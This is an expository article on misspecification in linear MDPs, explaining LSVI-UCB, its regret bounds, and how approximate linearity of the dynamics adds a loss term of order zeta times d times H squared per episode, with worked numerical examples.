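# Misspecification in linear MDPs: what learning guarantees lose when the dynamics are only approximately linear

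## What is a linear MDP, and what does its learning guarantee promise?

A linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP, is a mathematical model used in reinforcement learning, the study of how a learner can find good behaviour by trial and error. The learner moves through a set of states by choosing actions. Its rewards and the probabilities of its next state are linear functions of a short list of numbers, called features, which it can compute for every state and action. Linear MDPs are one of the few settings with a very large number of states in which researchers can prove how much data learning needs, and that amount depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

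Real environments are rarely exactly linear in features chosen in advance. Misspecification is the gap between the linear model and the environment. It can do more damage here than in ordinary prediction, because an error about one step affects the plans for every earlier step.

### Episodes, values and regret

The learner acts in episodes of $H$ steps. At step $h$ it sees a state $s$, picks an action $a$ from a finite set, and receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The environment then draws the next state $s'$ from a distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)$, which the learner does not know. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current step, state and action. The set of states may be infinite. Some papers minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and each result below keeps the form used in its source.

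A policy $\pi$ is a rule that names an action for every state and step. Its value $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the total reward the learner can expect from step $h$ to the end of the episode if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Its Q-function $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total if the learner first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have done, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together, with the average taken over the next state $s'$:

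$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\mid s,a\big] + r_h(s,a), \qquad V_{H+1}^\pi = 0.$$

The best policy has value $V^*$ and Q-function $Q^*$. In every state it takes the action with the largest $Q^*$, so a learner that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally. Since each reward is at most 1, all values lie between 0 and $H$.

The usual yardstick for a learner that must gather its own data is regret. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the gap between the reward an optimal policy would have collected and the reward the learner did collect. Over $K$ episodes, or $T = KH$ steps, with $s_1^k$ the first state of episode $k$ and $\pi_k$ the policy the learner used in it,

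$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\big].$$

The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero when regret over $K$ episodes grows like $\sqrt{K}$, but stays constant when regret grows in proportion to $K$.

When an environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions and the states share no structure, the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$. This guarantee is of little use to a robot with a camera, which will hardly ever see the same image twice. Such a learner needs some structure that lets it apply experience from visited states to unvisited ones.

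### The definition

The standard form of that structure comes from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Let $\phi$ be a known feature map, a function that turns each state and action into a vector of $d$ numbers. The process is a linear MDP if, for every step $h$, there are $d$ unknown signed measures $\mu_h = (\mu_h^{(1)}, \dots, \mu_h^{(d)})$ over the states and an unknown vector $\theta_h$ of $d$ numbers such that, for all $s$ and $a$,

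$$P_h(\cdot \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(\cdot)\rangle, \qquad r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h\rangle.$$

A signed measure assigns a number, possibly negative, to each set of next states. In the first equation, the distribution of the next state is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed signed measures, with the features as weights.

For example, a factory machine's next condition may be good, worn or broken. Suppose the operator can compute a strain index $x$ between 0 and 1 from the machine's present condition and upcoming load, and the features are $(1-x,\ x)$. The next condition's distribution is a mixture, weighted by these features, of $(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0)$ for no strain and $(0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.3)$ for full strain. At $x = 0.5$, the probabilities of good, worn and broken are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. The learner knows $x$ but not the two distributions. Under the linear model, the chance of a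 breakdown must increase linearly with $x$, as $0.3x$, so a machine that runs safely up to some threshold and then fails abruptly does not fit.

"Linear" means something different here than in control engineering, where the next state is a matrix times the current state, plus noise, and a matrix of fixed size determines the system completely. In a linear MDP, the measures $\mu_h$ can be anything that yields valid probabilities, so with infinitely many states the dynamics have infinitely many unknowns, and no finite amount of data can determine them all. The guarantees below still hold because the learner never has to estimate the full dynamics.

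The features must produce valid transition probabilities. These probabilities must sum to one, so $\langle\phi(s,a), \mu_h(\mathcal S)\rangle = 1$ for every state-action pair, where $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. All feature vectors therefore lie on one $(d-1)$-dimensional hyperplane. Every set of next states must also have nonnegative probability, which is harder to satisfy with features chosen for convenience.

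The definition also fixes scales: $\phi(s,a)$ has length at most 1, and $\theta_h$ and $\mu_h(\mathcal S)$ have length at most $\sqrt d$. Positive and negative mass can cancel in the total $\mu_h(\mathcal S)$, so *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) applies the $\sqrt d$ limit to the length of $\int f\,d\mu_h$ for every function $f$ with values between $-1$ and $1$.

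A tabular MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions is a special case. Each pair $(s,a)$ gets its own feature, so $\phi(s,a)$ has a 1 in that pair's coordinate and zeros elsewhere. The matching coordinate of $\mu_h$ is the distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)$, and the matching coordinate of $\theta_h$ is the reward $r_h(s,a)$. Both equations then hold exactly, with $d = SA$. Every finite MDP is therefore a linear MDP with enough features, and misspecification can arise when fewer are used.

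### Why every Q-function is linear

The property on which the learning algorithms rest takes two lines to prove. Put the definition into the Bellman equation:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle + \int V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\,\langle\phi(s,a), d\mu_h(s')\rangle$$

$$\phantom{Q_h^\pi(s,a)} = \Big\langle \phi(s,a),\ \theta_h + \int V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\,d\mu_h(s')\Big\rangle.$$

The second factor, which we call $w_h^\pi$, does not depend on $s$ or $a$, so $Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \langle\phi(s,a), w_h^\pi\rangle$ for every policy $\pi$. The norm of $w_h^\pi$ is at most $2H\sqrt d$.

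The same argument applies if we replace $V_{h+1}^\pi$ with any bounded function of the next state, even one that is not linear or not the value of any policy. The function's expected value is still linear in the features of the current state and action. A learning algorithm needs this stronger fact because its intermediate value estimates involve maxima over actions and cut-offs, which make them nonlinear. Jin and colleagues remark that it would be enough for this property to hold for the particular functions their algorithm produces.

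### How LSVI-UCB learns

Since $Q^*$ is linear, a learner only has to find $d$ numbers per step. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB), estimates them by regression. Before each episode $k$, it computes the estimates backwards from the last step, and then it acts in the episode.

1. Set the estimate $Q_{H+1}$ to zero, since no reward follows the last step.
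2. For $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$, go through all earlier episodes. For each one, take the features of the state and action at step $h$, and as the target take the reward received plus the largest current estimate $\max_a Q_{h+1}(s',a)$ at the state $s'$ that followed.
3. Fit the targets by a linear function of the features, with a small penalty on large weights. The result is a weight vector $w_h$.
4. Add a bonus for uncertainty and cap the sum at $H$. With $\phi_i$ for the feature vector of the state and action at step $h$ of episode $i$, the new estimate is

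$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{\langle\phi(s,a), w_h\rangle + \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\ H\Big\}, \qquad \Lambda_h = I + \sum_{i<k}\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

5. Run the episode, always taking the action with the largest $Q_h$.

The matrix $\Lambda_h$ records how much past data cover each direction in feature space. In the tabular case, $\Lambda_h$ is diagonal, and its entry for a pair $(s,a)$ is $n+1$, where $n$ is the number of visits to that pair, so the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n+1}$. With general features, $n$ becomes an effective count that measures how much evidence all past data provide about the direction $\phi(s,a)$, even if the learner has never visited state $s$.

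Jin and colleagues set the multiplier $\beta$ to order $dH$, up to a logarithmic factor. This is large enough that, with high probability, $Q_h$ is at least $Q_h^*$ for every state and action, so the learner is optimistic. When it picks an action because the estimate is high, either the action is good and the learner loses nothing, or the action is poor and the visit adds data in the direction where the estimate was too high, which helps correct it.

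The regret bound follows from adding up the bonuses. Because the estimates are optimistic, the loss in an episode is at most the gap between the estimated value and the value the learner really obtains. Jin and colleagues show that this gap is at most two bonuses per step along the path taken, plus random noise with mean zero. There are only $d$ directions to explore, so the square roots in step 4, summed over $K$ episodes at a fixed $h$, come to no more than about $\sqrt{dK}$. Multiply by $H$ steps and by $\beta \approx dH$, and the total is

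$$dH\cdot H\sqrt{dK} = \sqrt{d^3H^4K} = \sqrt{d^3H^3T}.$$

The noise adds only about $H\sqrt T$, so with high probability the regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, which was new in 2019 for a polynomial-time algorithm without a simulator. Methods adapted from linear bandits, the one-step case $H=1$, have regret that grows exponentially with $H$.

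If every episode starts in the same state, the bound also implies how many episodes the learner needs to find a good policy. The learner can choose one of its $K$ policies at random and keep it. The average loss is about $\sqrt{d^3H^4/K}$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Jin and colleagues print $d^3H^3/\varepsilon^2$, which is a factor of $H$ smaller than their regret bound implies. With ten features, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 1$ out of a possible 10, learning takes about ten million episodes, with constants and logarithms set to one. The corresponding figure for a table with a million states and ten actions is about ten billion, even for the best tabular method.

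The algorithm is weaker on computation. In each new episode, it recomputes the regression targets for the data from all earlier episodes, so its running time grows with the square of the number of episodes and its memory use grows linearly. In *Efficient, Low-Regret, Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, John, Maniu and colleagues (2024) found the memory use prohibitive for large problems and proposed variants that discard part of the data.

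### The best known rate

LSVI-UCB is not optimal. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves a regret lower bound of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ for a related model, in which the dynamics are an unknown mixture of known components. The bound also applies to linear MDPs, so no algorithm can beat this rate on all of them. The regret of LSVI-UCB is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$.

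He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, closed the gap with the refined algorithm LSVI-UCB++, and Agarwal and colleagues reached the same leading rate independently. The factor $\sqrt d$ arose because the regression targets depend on value estimates computed from the same data, so Jin and colleagues needed an error bound that held for every value function the algorithm might produce. He and colleagues split the estimate into the optimal value function, which is fixed and so doesn't need such a broad bound, and a remainder that shrinks as learning proceeds. The factor $\sqrt H$ came from a bonus scaled to the largest possible value, $H$, although the next state's value usually varies much less than that. LSVI-UCB++ estimates the variance of that value and gives noisier observations less weight in the regression.

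In exchange, the bound included an additive term of $d^7H^8$. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs*, from November 2026, gives the sharpest guarantee so far for an efficient algorithm. Its method, VA-LSVI-UCB++, has regret of order $d\sqrt{H^3K} + d^5H^4$ in the worst case and $d^5H^4$ when the transitions are deterministic.

The additive terms determine which bound is useful. Regret can never exceed $HK$, so a bound is informative only once it falls below $HK$. The last column below shows when this happens for $d = H = 10$, again with constants and logarithms set to one. ELEANOR is an earlier algorithm for which no efficient implementation is known.

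| Algorithm | Regret bound | Efficient to run | Episodes before the bound falls below $HK$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | yes | $10^5$ |
| ELEANOR | $d\sqrt{H^4K}$ | no | $10^4$ |
| LSVI-UCB++ | $d\sqrt{H^3K} + d^7H^8$ | yes | $10^{14}$ |
| VA-LSVI-UCB++ | $d\sqrt{H^3K} + d^5H^4$ | yes | $10^8$ |

On these numbers the bound for VA-LSVI-UCB++ drops below the one for plain LSVI-UCB only after about a hundred billion episodes. The optimal rate is settled for very long runs. For shorter ones the 2019 bound is still the best that an algorithm in the table can offer at reasonable computing cost. (These are bounds and not measurements, and the newer algorithms may well do better than their proofs.)

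Even the optimal rate for linear MDPs is loose when applied to a tabular MDP. Setting $d = SA$ gives $SA\sqrt{H^3K}$, while the best tabular methods achieve $\sqrt{SA}\,\sqrt{H^3K}$. The linear rate is larger because it must hold for every linear MDP with $SA$ features, and some of these are far harder than tabular MDPs.

All these rates are for the worst case. If the best action in each state beats the others by at least some gap $\Delta$, regret grows much more slowly. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) proved in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that, under this condition, LSVI-UCB++ has expected regret of order $d^2H^3/\Delta + d^6H^5$, up to logarithms, and that no algorithm can achieve regret below order $dH^3\log K/\Delta$.

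### When the process is only approximately linear

Jin and colleagues also defined the relaxed model in which most of the theory of misspecification works. A process is a $\zeta$-approximate linear MDP if there are measures $\mu_h$ and vectors $\theta_h$, with the same scales as before, such that for every step, state and action

$$\big\|P_h(\cdot\mid s,a) - \langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(\cdot)\rangle\big\|_{\text{TV}} \le \zeta, \qquad \big|r_h(s,a) - \langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle\big| \le \zeta.$$

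The subscript TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For the machine at strain 0.5, the linear model gives the next condition probabilities $(0.6,\ 0.25,\ 0.15)$ of being good, worn or broken. Suppose the true probabilities are $(0.55,\ 0.25,\ 0.20)$. The probabilities of "good" and "broken" each differ by 0.05, and no event differs by more, so the distance is 0.05. If a good machine has value 10, a worn one 6 and a broken one 0, the linear model predicts an average next value of 7.5, while the true average is 7.0. The error of 0.5 equals the distance times the largest value. The definition uses total variation distance because, when values range from 0 to 10, a distance of 0.05 can't produce a larger error than this.

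A model's error can be tiny for every individual next state and still do the same damage. Suppose there are 1,000 possible next states and the model gives each a probability of 0.001, while the true probability is 0.0011 for half of them and 0.0009 for the other half. No single probability is off by more than 0.0001, but the total variation distance is again 0.05, and if the more likely half is also the valuable half, the prediction is off by 0.05 times the spread in values. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes*, point out that some hardness results use this weaker, entrywise measure of error, whereas the positive results for linear MDPs use total variation, so a value of $\zeta$ from one group of theorems cannot be used directly in the other.

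The condition is also uniform over all states and actions, including those that no sensible policy would reach, so a poor approximation in one small part of the environment is enough to make $\zeta$ large. At $\zeta = 1$, every process satisfies the condition with all measures and weights set to zero.

Approximate linearity of the process passes to the Q-functions. Repeat the two-line proof with the errors included: the reward contributes at most $\zeta$ and the next-state value at most $H\zeta$, so for every policy there are weights $w_h^\pi$ with

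$$\big|Q_h^\pi(s,a) - \langle\phi(s,a), w_h^\pi\rangle\big| \le 2H\zeta.$$

For the machine, with $\zeta = 0.05$ and ten steps, every Q-function lies within 1 of a linear function on a scale from 0 to 10. The errors of later steps do not accumulate in this bound because the proof uses the policy's true value in the Bellman equation at each step. A learner has only its own estimates, which include the errors of all later steps, so LSVI-UCB has an additional regret term proportional to $\zeta T$.

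## Where does the proof use linear dynamics, and what does an error there cost?

The regret proof for LSVI-UCB needs linear dynamics in only one step, where it transfers the regression's estimates from visited state-action pairs to pairs the learner has never tried. Optimism and the bound on each episode's loss both depend on that transfer. The steps that bound the random noise and sum the bonuses hold for any dynamics. To find how misspecification changes the regret bound, Jin and colleagues repeat the transfer with an error in it and follow the error through the rest of the proof.

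### How the regression reaches unvisited pairs

Let $V_{h+1}(s') = \max_a Q_{h+1}(s',a)$ be the learner's current estimate of the value of the next state, and let

$$u_h(s,a) = \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

be the uncertainty at $(s,a)$, which the multiplier $\beta$ turns into a bonus. Without the bonus, the learner's estimate for $(s,a)$ is

$$\langle\phi(s,a), w_h\rangle = \phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{i<k}\phi_i\,\big[r_i + V_{h+1}(s_i')\big],$$

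a weighted sum of rewards and next-state values from past episodes. Almost all of them come from other state-action pairs. The sum should nevertheless come close to the reward at $(s,a)$ plus the average of $V_{h+1}$ over the states that follow $(s,a)$.

Part of the error is noise, because each $s_i'$ is a single random draw. Jin and colleagues show, without using linear dynamics, that replacing $V_{h+1}(s_i')$ with its average over the draw changes the estimate by at most order $dH\,u_h(s,a)$. The factor $d$ arises because the bound must hold for every function $V_{h+1}$ that the learner could build from its $d$ weights and $d\times d$ matrix.

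The transfer does. In a linear MDP, the average of $V_{h+1}$ after any pair $(s_i,a_i)$ equals $\langle\phi_i, m_h\rangle$, where $m_h = \int V_{h+1}\,d\mu_h$ is the same vector for every pair. Therefore

$$\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{i<k}\phi_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\mid s_i,a_i\big] = \Lambda_h^{-1}\Big(\sum_{i<k}\phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)m_h \approx m_h.$$

The approximation ignores only the small penalty inside $\Lambda_h$. Multiplying by $\phi(s,a)$ gives the right average for $(s,a)$, even if the learner has never visited that pair. If different pairs needed different vectors, the matrices would not cancel, and the answer would depend on which pairs the learner happened to visit.

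The same structure keeps errors from compounding over the episode. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the polynomial dependence on $H$ to the regression error at each step being linear in the features, so that it can lie only in those of the $d$ directions that the data have not yet covered. The dynamics must also behave well on nonlinear value functions, because $V_{h+1}$ is not linear. If they behave well only on linear ones, the errors of a bonus-based method can grow exponentially, according to *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020).

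Optimism follows from the transfer by working backwards from the last step. For any policy $\pi$, Jin and colleagues prove that

$$\langle\phi(s,a),w_h\rangle - Q_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s') - V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\mid s,a\big] + \Delta_h(s,a),$$

$$|\Delta_h(s,a)| \le \beta\,u_h(s,a).$$

Let $\pi$ be the optimal policy. Both values are zero after the last step, so the estimate at step $H$ is at most $\beta u_H$ below $Q_H^*$, and adding the bonus raises it to at least $Q_H^*$. The expectation on the right is then at least zero at step $H-1$, so the same bonus is enough there too, and the argument repeats back to step 1. It needs the limit on $\Delta_h$ at every state-action pair, including the best action in a state the learner has never seen, and only the extrapolation provides that.

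Setting $\pi$ to the learner's own policy gives the other half of the proof, that the gap between estimated and real value is at most two bonuses per step.

### What an error does to the extrapolation

The factory machine has strain index $x$ and features $(1-x,\ x)$. Suppose the learner has data only at strains 0.4 and 0.6, and that the true average next-state values lie 0.1 below the linear model at 0.4 and 0.1 above it at 0.6. The fitted line passes through both points, so its slope is too steep by 1, and its prediction at full strain is too high by 0.5. More episodes at the same two strains would reduce the learner's uncertainty about the line without correcting this error.

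When a regression makes predictions for cases unlike its training data, it can multiply the model's error, even with infinite data. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this misspecification amplification. Ordinary prediction avoids it if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. For that setting, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give a mean squared error of about $d/n + \varepsilon^2$ for $n$ samples and a model error of $\varepsilon$, with no factor of $d$ on the second term. A reinforcement learner can't rely on this, because it has to evaluate actions that its data hardly cover.

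For the general case, let $w_h^\pi$ be the weights whose linear function is within $2H\zeta$ of $Q_h^\pi$ everywhere, as in the relaxed model of the previous section. Jin and colleagues split the difference $w_h - w_h^\pi$ into four pieces. The table gives each piece's effect on the estimate at $(s,a)$, where $u$ stands for $u_h(s,a)$.

| Piece | Source | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | the regression's preference for small weights | at most $2H\sqrt d\,u$ |
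| Noise | random next states | order $dH\,u$ |
| Carry-over | the difference between $V_{h+1}$ and $V_{h+1}^\pi$ | its true average after $(s,a)$, up to $2H\zeta + 2H\sqrt d\,u$ |
| Misspecification | the linear model's error at each past data point | at most $2H\zeta\sqrt{dk}\,u$ |

The exact proof has no misspecification piece. This piece equals $\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{i<k}\phi_i\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the linear model's error in the reward plus its error in the average of $V_{h+1}$ at the $i$-th data point. The reward contributes at most $\zeta$ to $\varepsilon_i$. The average contributes at most $H\zeta$, since total variation distance limits the error for any function with values between 0 and $H$, and little more is known about the learner's own $V_{h+1}$. So $|\varepsilon_i| \le 2H\zeta$.

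Random noise partly cancels in such a sum. The errors $\varepsilon_i$ need not, because the model's error at a given pair is the same on every visit for a given $V_{h+1}$. The proof therefore allows each $\varepsilon_i$ the worst possible sign, as if an adversary had chosen it, and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$\Big|\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{i<k}\phi_i\varepsilon_i\Big| \le 2H\zeta\sum_{i<k}\big|\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_i\big| \le 2H\zeta\sqrt{dk}\;u_h(s,a).$$

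The factor $\sqrt{dk}$ arises because the squared uncertainties of all $k$ past data points, measured with the current $\Lambda_h$, add up to at most $d$.

With $k$ episodes on the machine, split evenly between strains 0.4 and 0.6, the uncertainty at full strain is about $5.1/\sqrt k$. For errors of 0.1, the inequality bounds the error at full strain by $0.1\sqrt{2k}\times 5.1/\sqrt k \approx 0.72$, and the actual error is 0.5. The bound does not depend on $k$, because the uncertainty shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$ while the factor in front of it grows like $\sqrt k$.

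The inequality is looser than necessary. For one-step problems, Lattimore and colleagues apply Cauchy–Schwarz in a different order, which replaces $\sqrt{dk}$ with $\sqrt k$ and gives 0.51 for the machine.

### Optimism with a slack, and a bonus that grows

The bonus has to cover everything in the table that scales with $u$. In the exact case a multiplier of order $dH$ was enough. Now, leaving out logarithms and constants, it must be

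$$\beta_k = dH + H\zeta\sqrt{dk}.$$

The learner must therefore know $\zeta$, or an upper bound on it, in advance. This is a strong requirement in practice, and later algorithms remove it.

The two parts of $\beta_k$ are equal when $k = d/\zeta^2$. Before then, the part that covers noise is larger, and the part added for the model's error changes the bonus little. With ten features and $\zeta = 0.001$, the two parts become equal after ten million episodes.

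Even the larger bonus does not restore optimism fully. At each step an error of up to $4H\zeta$ remains that doesn't scale with $u$: $2H\zeta$ because $Q_h^\pi$ is not quite linear, and $2H\zeta$ from the carry-over piece. These errors add up over the remaining steps, so Jin and colleagues can show only that

$$Q_h(s,a) \ge Q_h^*(s,a) - 4H(H+1-h)\,\zeta.$$

At the first step the slack is $4H^2\zeta$. If the learner underestimates the value of the best action by up to this amount, it may not choose that action, and it may never correct the mistake because it gets no data about actions it does not take.

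The growing bonus also changes how the learner explores. In an exact linear MDP, the bonus for an action with its own feature and $n$ visits is about $dH/\sqrt n$, which changes only when the learner tries the action, falling with each visit. Misspecification adds $H\zeta\sqrt{dk/n}$, which depends on $n/k$, the share of episodes in which the learner has tried the action. If the learner stops trying an action, its bonus rises until the learner tries it again.

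A learner can lose reward by guarding against misspecification even when the linear model is exact. For example, the linear model exactly fits a one-step problem with ten actions, each with its own feature, but a learner might assume $\zeta = 0.01$ to be safe. Once the ordinary bonus has faded, this learner still picks an action that is 0.3 worse than the best whenever that action's share of the episodes falls below about 1 per cent. If the other nine actions are all this much worse, the learner spends about 8 per cent of its episodes on them, however long it runs.

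*Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Vial, Parulekar and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar effect when the multiplier starts at its final size, of order $\zeta\sqrt K$. The learner then has to explore all actions evenly for about $K\zeta^2$ rounds before the bonuses fall to order one.

### What happens if the bonus stays the same

Keeping the old bonus and accepting a small loss of optimism can fail badly. Lattimore and colleagues show this with a noiseless example for LinUCB, the one-step algorithm that LSVI-UCB extends to longer episodes.

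In the first $n/2$ rounds the learner has only one action available. Its features are $(\varepsilon, 0)$ in odd rounds and $(0, \varepsilon)$ in even rounds. The linear part of the reward has weights $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, so it equals $\varepsilon/2$ in odd rounds and $-\varepsilon/2$ in even rounds. The true rewards are $-\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon/2$, which differ from the linear part by $\varepsilon$, the most that the misspecification allows. These rewards fit the weights $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ perfectly, so the regression converges to the correct weights with their signs reversed.

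In the second half, the learner chooses between an action with features $(2,1)$, whose true reward is $\tfrac12$, and one with features $(0,0)$, whose reward is 0. Its estimate for the good action is about $-\tfrac12$. By then the standard bonus for that action has shrunk to order $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$, up to logarithms. If this is less than $\tfrac12$, the learner picks the worthless action in every remaining round, and it never sees the reward that would correct the estimate. It loses $\tfrac12$ per round for $n/2$ rounds, or $n/4$ in total. (Lattimore and colleagues print $n/2$, which their numbers do not support.)

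The loss per round is the same however small $\varepsilon$ is. A smaller $\varepsilon$ only delays the failure. With the standard LinUCB bonus, the failure takes about half a million rounds to appear for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 70 million for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In a shorter run, the bonus would still be large enough for the learner to try the good action and discover its reward. More data hurts here because it makes the learner confident in a wrong estimate.

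Lattimore and colleagues repair the algorithm by adding $\varepsilon\sum_s|a^\top G^{-1}X_s|$ to the bonus of an action with features $a$, where the $X_s$ are the features of past actions and $G$ corresponds to $\Lambda_h$. When the second half begins, this extra bonus is about 3 for the good action if $n$ is large. This outweighs the estimate of $-\tfrac12$, so the learner tries the good action.

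Optimism is sufficient for learning but not always necessary. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (2026) proves that with exactly linear rewards, LinUCB can work with a bonus too small to guarantee optimism if the set of available feature vectors has a suitably curved boundary, because the curvature makes it explore every direction. But on a two-dimensional polygon, every sufficiently small bonus leads to regret proportional to the number of rounds with constant probability. The LSVI-UCB analysis assumes finitely many actions, so the set of feature vectors available in any one state is more like the polygon than the curved set.

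### The regret theorem

With the larger bonus in place, the rest of the proof goes through as before. At a fixed step $h$, a second use of Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the sum of the bonuses over $K$ episodes by

$$\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K\beta_k^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K u_k^2\Big)^{1/2} \lesssim \big(dH\sqrt K + H\zeta\sqrt d\,K\big)\sqrt d = H\sqrt{d^3K} + \zeta dHK,$$

where $u_k$ is the uncertainty at the pair visited in episode $k$. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to constants and logarithms". Summing over the $H$ steps gives the theorem of Jin and colleagues for a $\zeta$-approximate linear MDP. With high probability,

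$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim \sqrt{d^3H^3T} + \zeta dHT.$$

The slack in optimism adds only a term of order $\zeta HT$, which the second term absorbs. (The printed recursion for the per-step gap omits an error of $4H\zeta$ that its own proof contains. Putting it back changes only the constant.)

Since $T = KH$, the extra loss is $\zeta dH^2$ per episode. One factor of $H$ is the scale of the values, and the other is the number of steps at which the error recurs. The factor $d$ comes from extrapolation, with one $\sqrt d$ from the bound on the misspecification piece and the other from the sum of the uncertainties. The sharper inequality of Lattimore and colleagues would remove the first $\sqrt d$ here too, since it doesn't depend on having a single step. This would reduce the per-episode loss to $\zeta\sqrt d\,H^2$, still with $\zeta$ known in advance.

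The theorem also applies when the goal is to find one good policy, regardless of losses during learning. If every episode starts in the same state, the learner can find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ plus order $\zeta dH^2$ of the best. Collecting more data can make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small but doesn't reduce the $\zeta dH^2$ term.

More data does not help because the two effects of $k$ cancel, as in the machine example. After many episodes, the typical uncertainty at the pairs the learner visits is about $\sqrt{d/k}$, and multiplying it by $H\zeta\sqrt{dk}$ leaves $\zeta dH$ at every step. Methods without bonuses have a similar term. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies processes whose randomness comes from outside inputs that the learner cannot influence, so it does not need to explore. Its bound still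 contains a term proportional to $K$ times the approximation error. An upper bound for one algorithm does not show how much of the loss every algorithm must suffer.

The second term in the theorem also has a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$, so the bound grows slightly faster than $T$. Vial and colleagues object that such a bound becomes trivial as $K$ goes to infinity, because no policy can have regret above $HK$. For LinUCB, they remove this extra growth by raising the regression penalty from 1 to $1 + K\zeta^2$, and they expect the same change to work for LSVI-UCB.

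### The bound in numbers

If $d = 10$ and $H = 10$, an episode's total reward is at most 10. With constants and logarithms set to one, the extra loss per episode is $1000\,\zeta$. The other term of the bound, divided by $K$, is $\sqrt{10^7/K}$, which falls below the extra loss after $d/\zeta^2$ episodes.

| $\zeta$ | Extra loss per episode | Share of the maximum reward | Episodes until the extra loss dominates |
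|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1% | $10^9$ |
| 0.001 | 1 | 10% | $10^7$ |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100% | $10^5$ |

At $\zeta = 0.001$, the whole bound is 2 per episode after ten million episodes and 1.1 after a billion. At $\zeta = 0.01$, the bound is uninformative, because even a learner that earned nothing would satisfy it. The bound can be informative only if $\zeta$ is below $1/(dH)$, which is 0.01 here, and the constants and logarithms make the real requirement stricter.

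With an error of 0.01, the linear model gives the probability of every event, after every state and action, to within one percentage point. The machine with two features in the previous section had $\zeta = 0.05$, and over ten steps all its Q-functions were within 1 of a linear function. But the bound on the loss is $0.05 \times 2 \times 100 = 10$, the full range of the rewards.

These figures limit what the theorem can guarantee and do not predict how LSVI-UCB will perform. Its loss would reach the bound only if the model's errors took the worst sign at nearly every data point, at every step of the episode, in exactly the directions where the learner extrapolates. The bound can be uninformative even when the model has no error. Wang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation under Adaptivity Constraints*, ran LSVI-UCB and two variants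 of it for 2,500 episodes on an exactly linear MDP with 13 features and ten steps. For a run of that size, the bound, with constants and logarithms again set to one, is about 94 per episode, although no episode can earn more than 10. An error of $\zeta = 0.05$ would add 65.

The loss is much smaller in some cases. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) describes one-step problems in which the linear model has large errors, but the fitted model still ranks the best action first no matter how the learner sampled the actions. LinUCB then keeps its usual regret of order $d\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, with no term linear in $T$. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) studies models whose error at each action shrinks with the gap between that action and the best one. LinUCB's average regret then goes to zero, whereas earlier guarantees under a uniform error all had regret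 proportional to $T$.

For longer episodes, Zhang and colleagues' work on constant regret gives a variant of LSVI-UCB for misspecified linear MDPs where the best action in each state beats the others by at least $\Delta$. If $\zeta$ is small enough compared with $\Delta$, the total regret is of order $d^3H^5/\Delta$, up to logarithms, and does not grow with the number of episodes. The model's errors in the values are then too small to change which action looks best.

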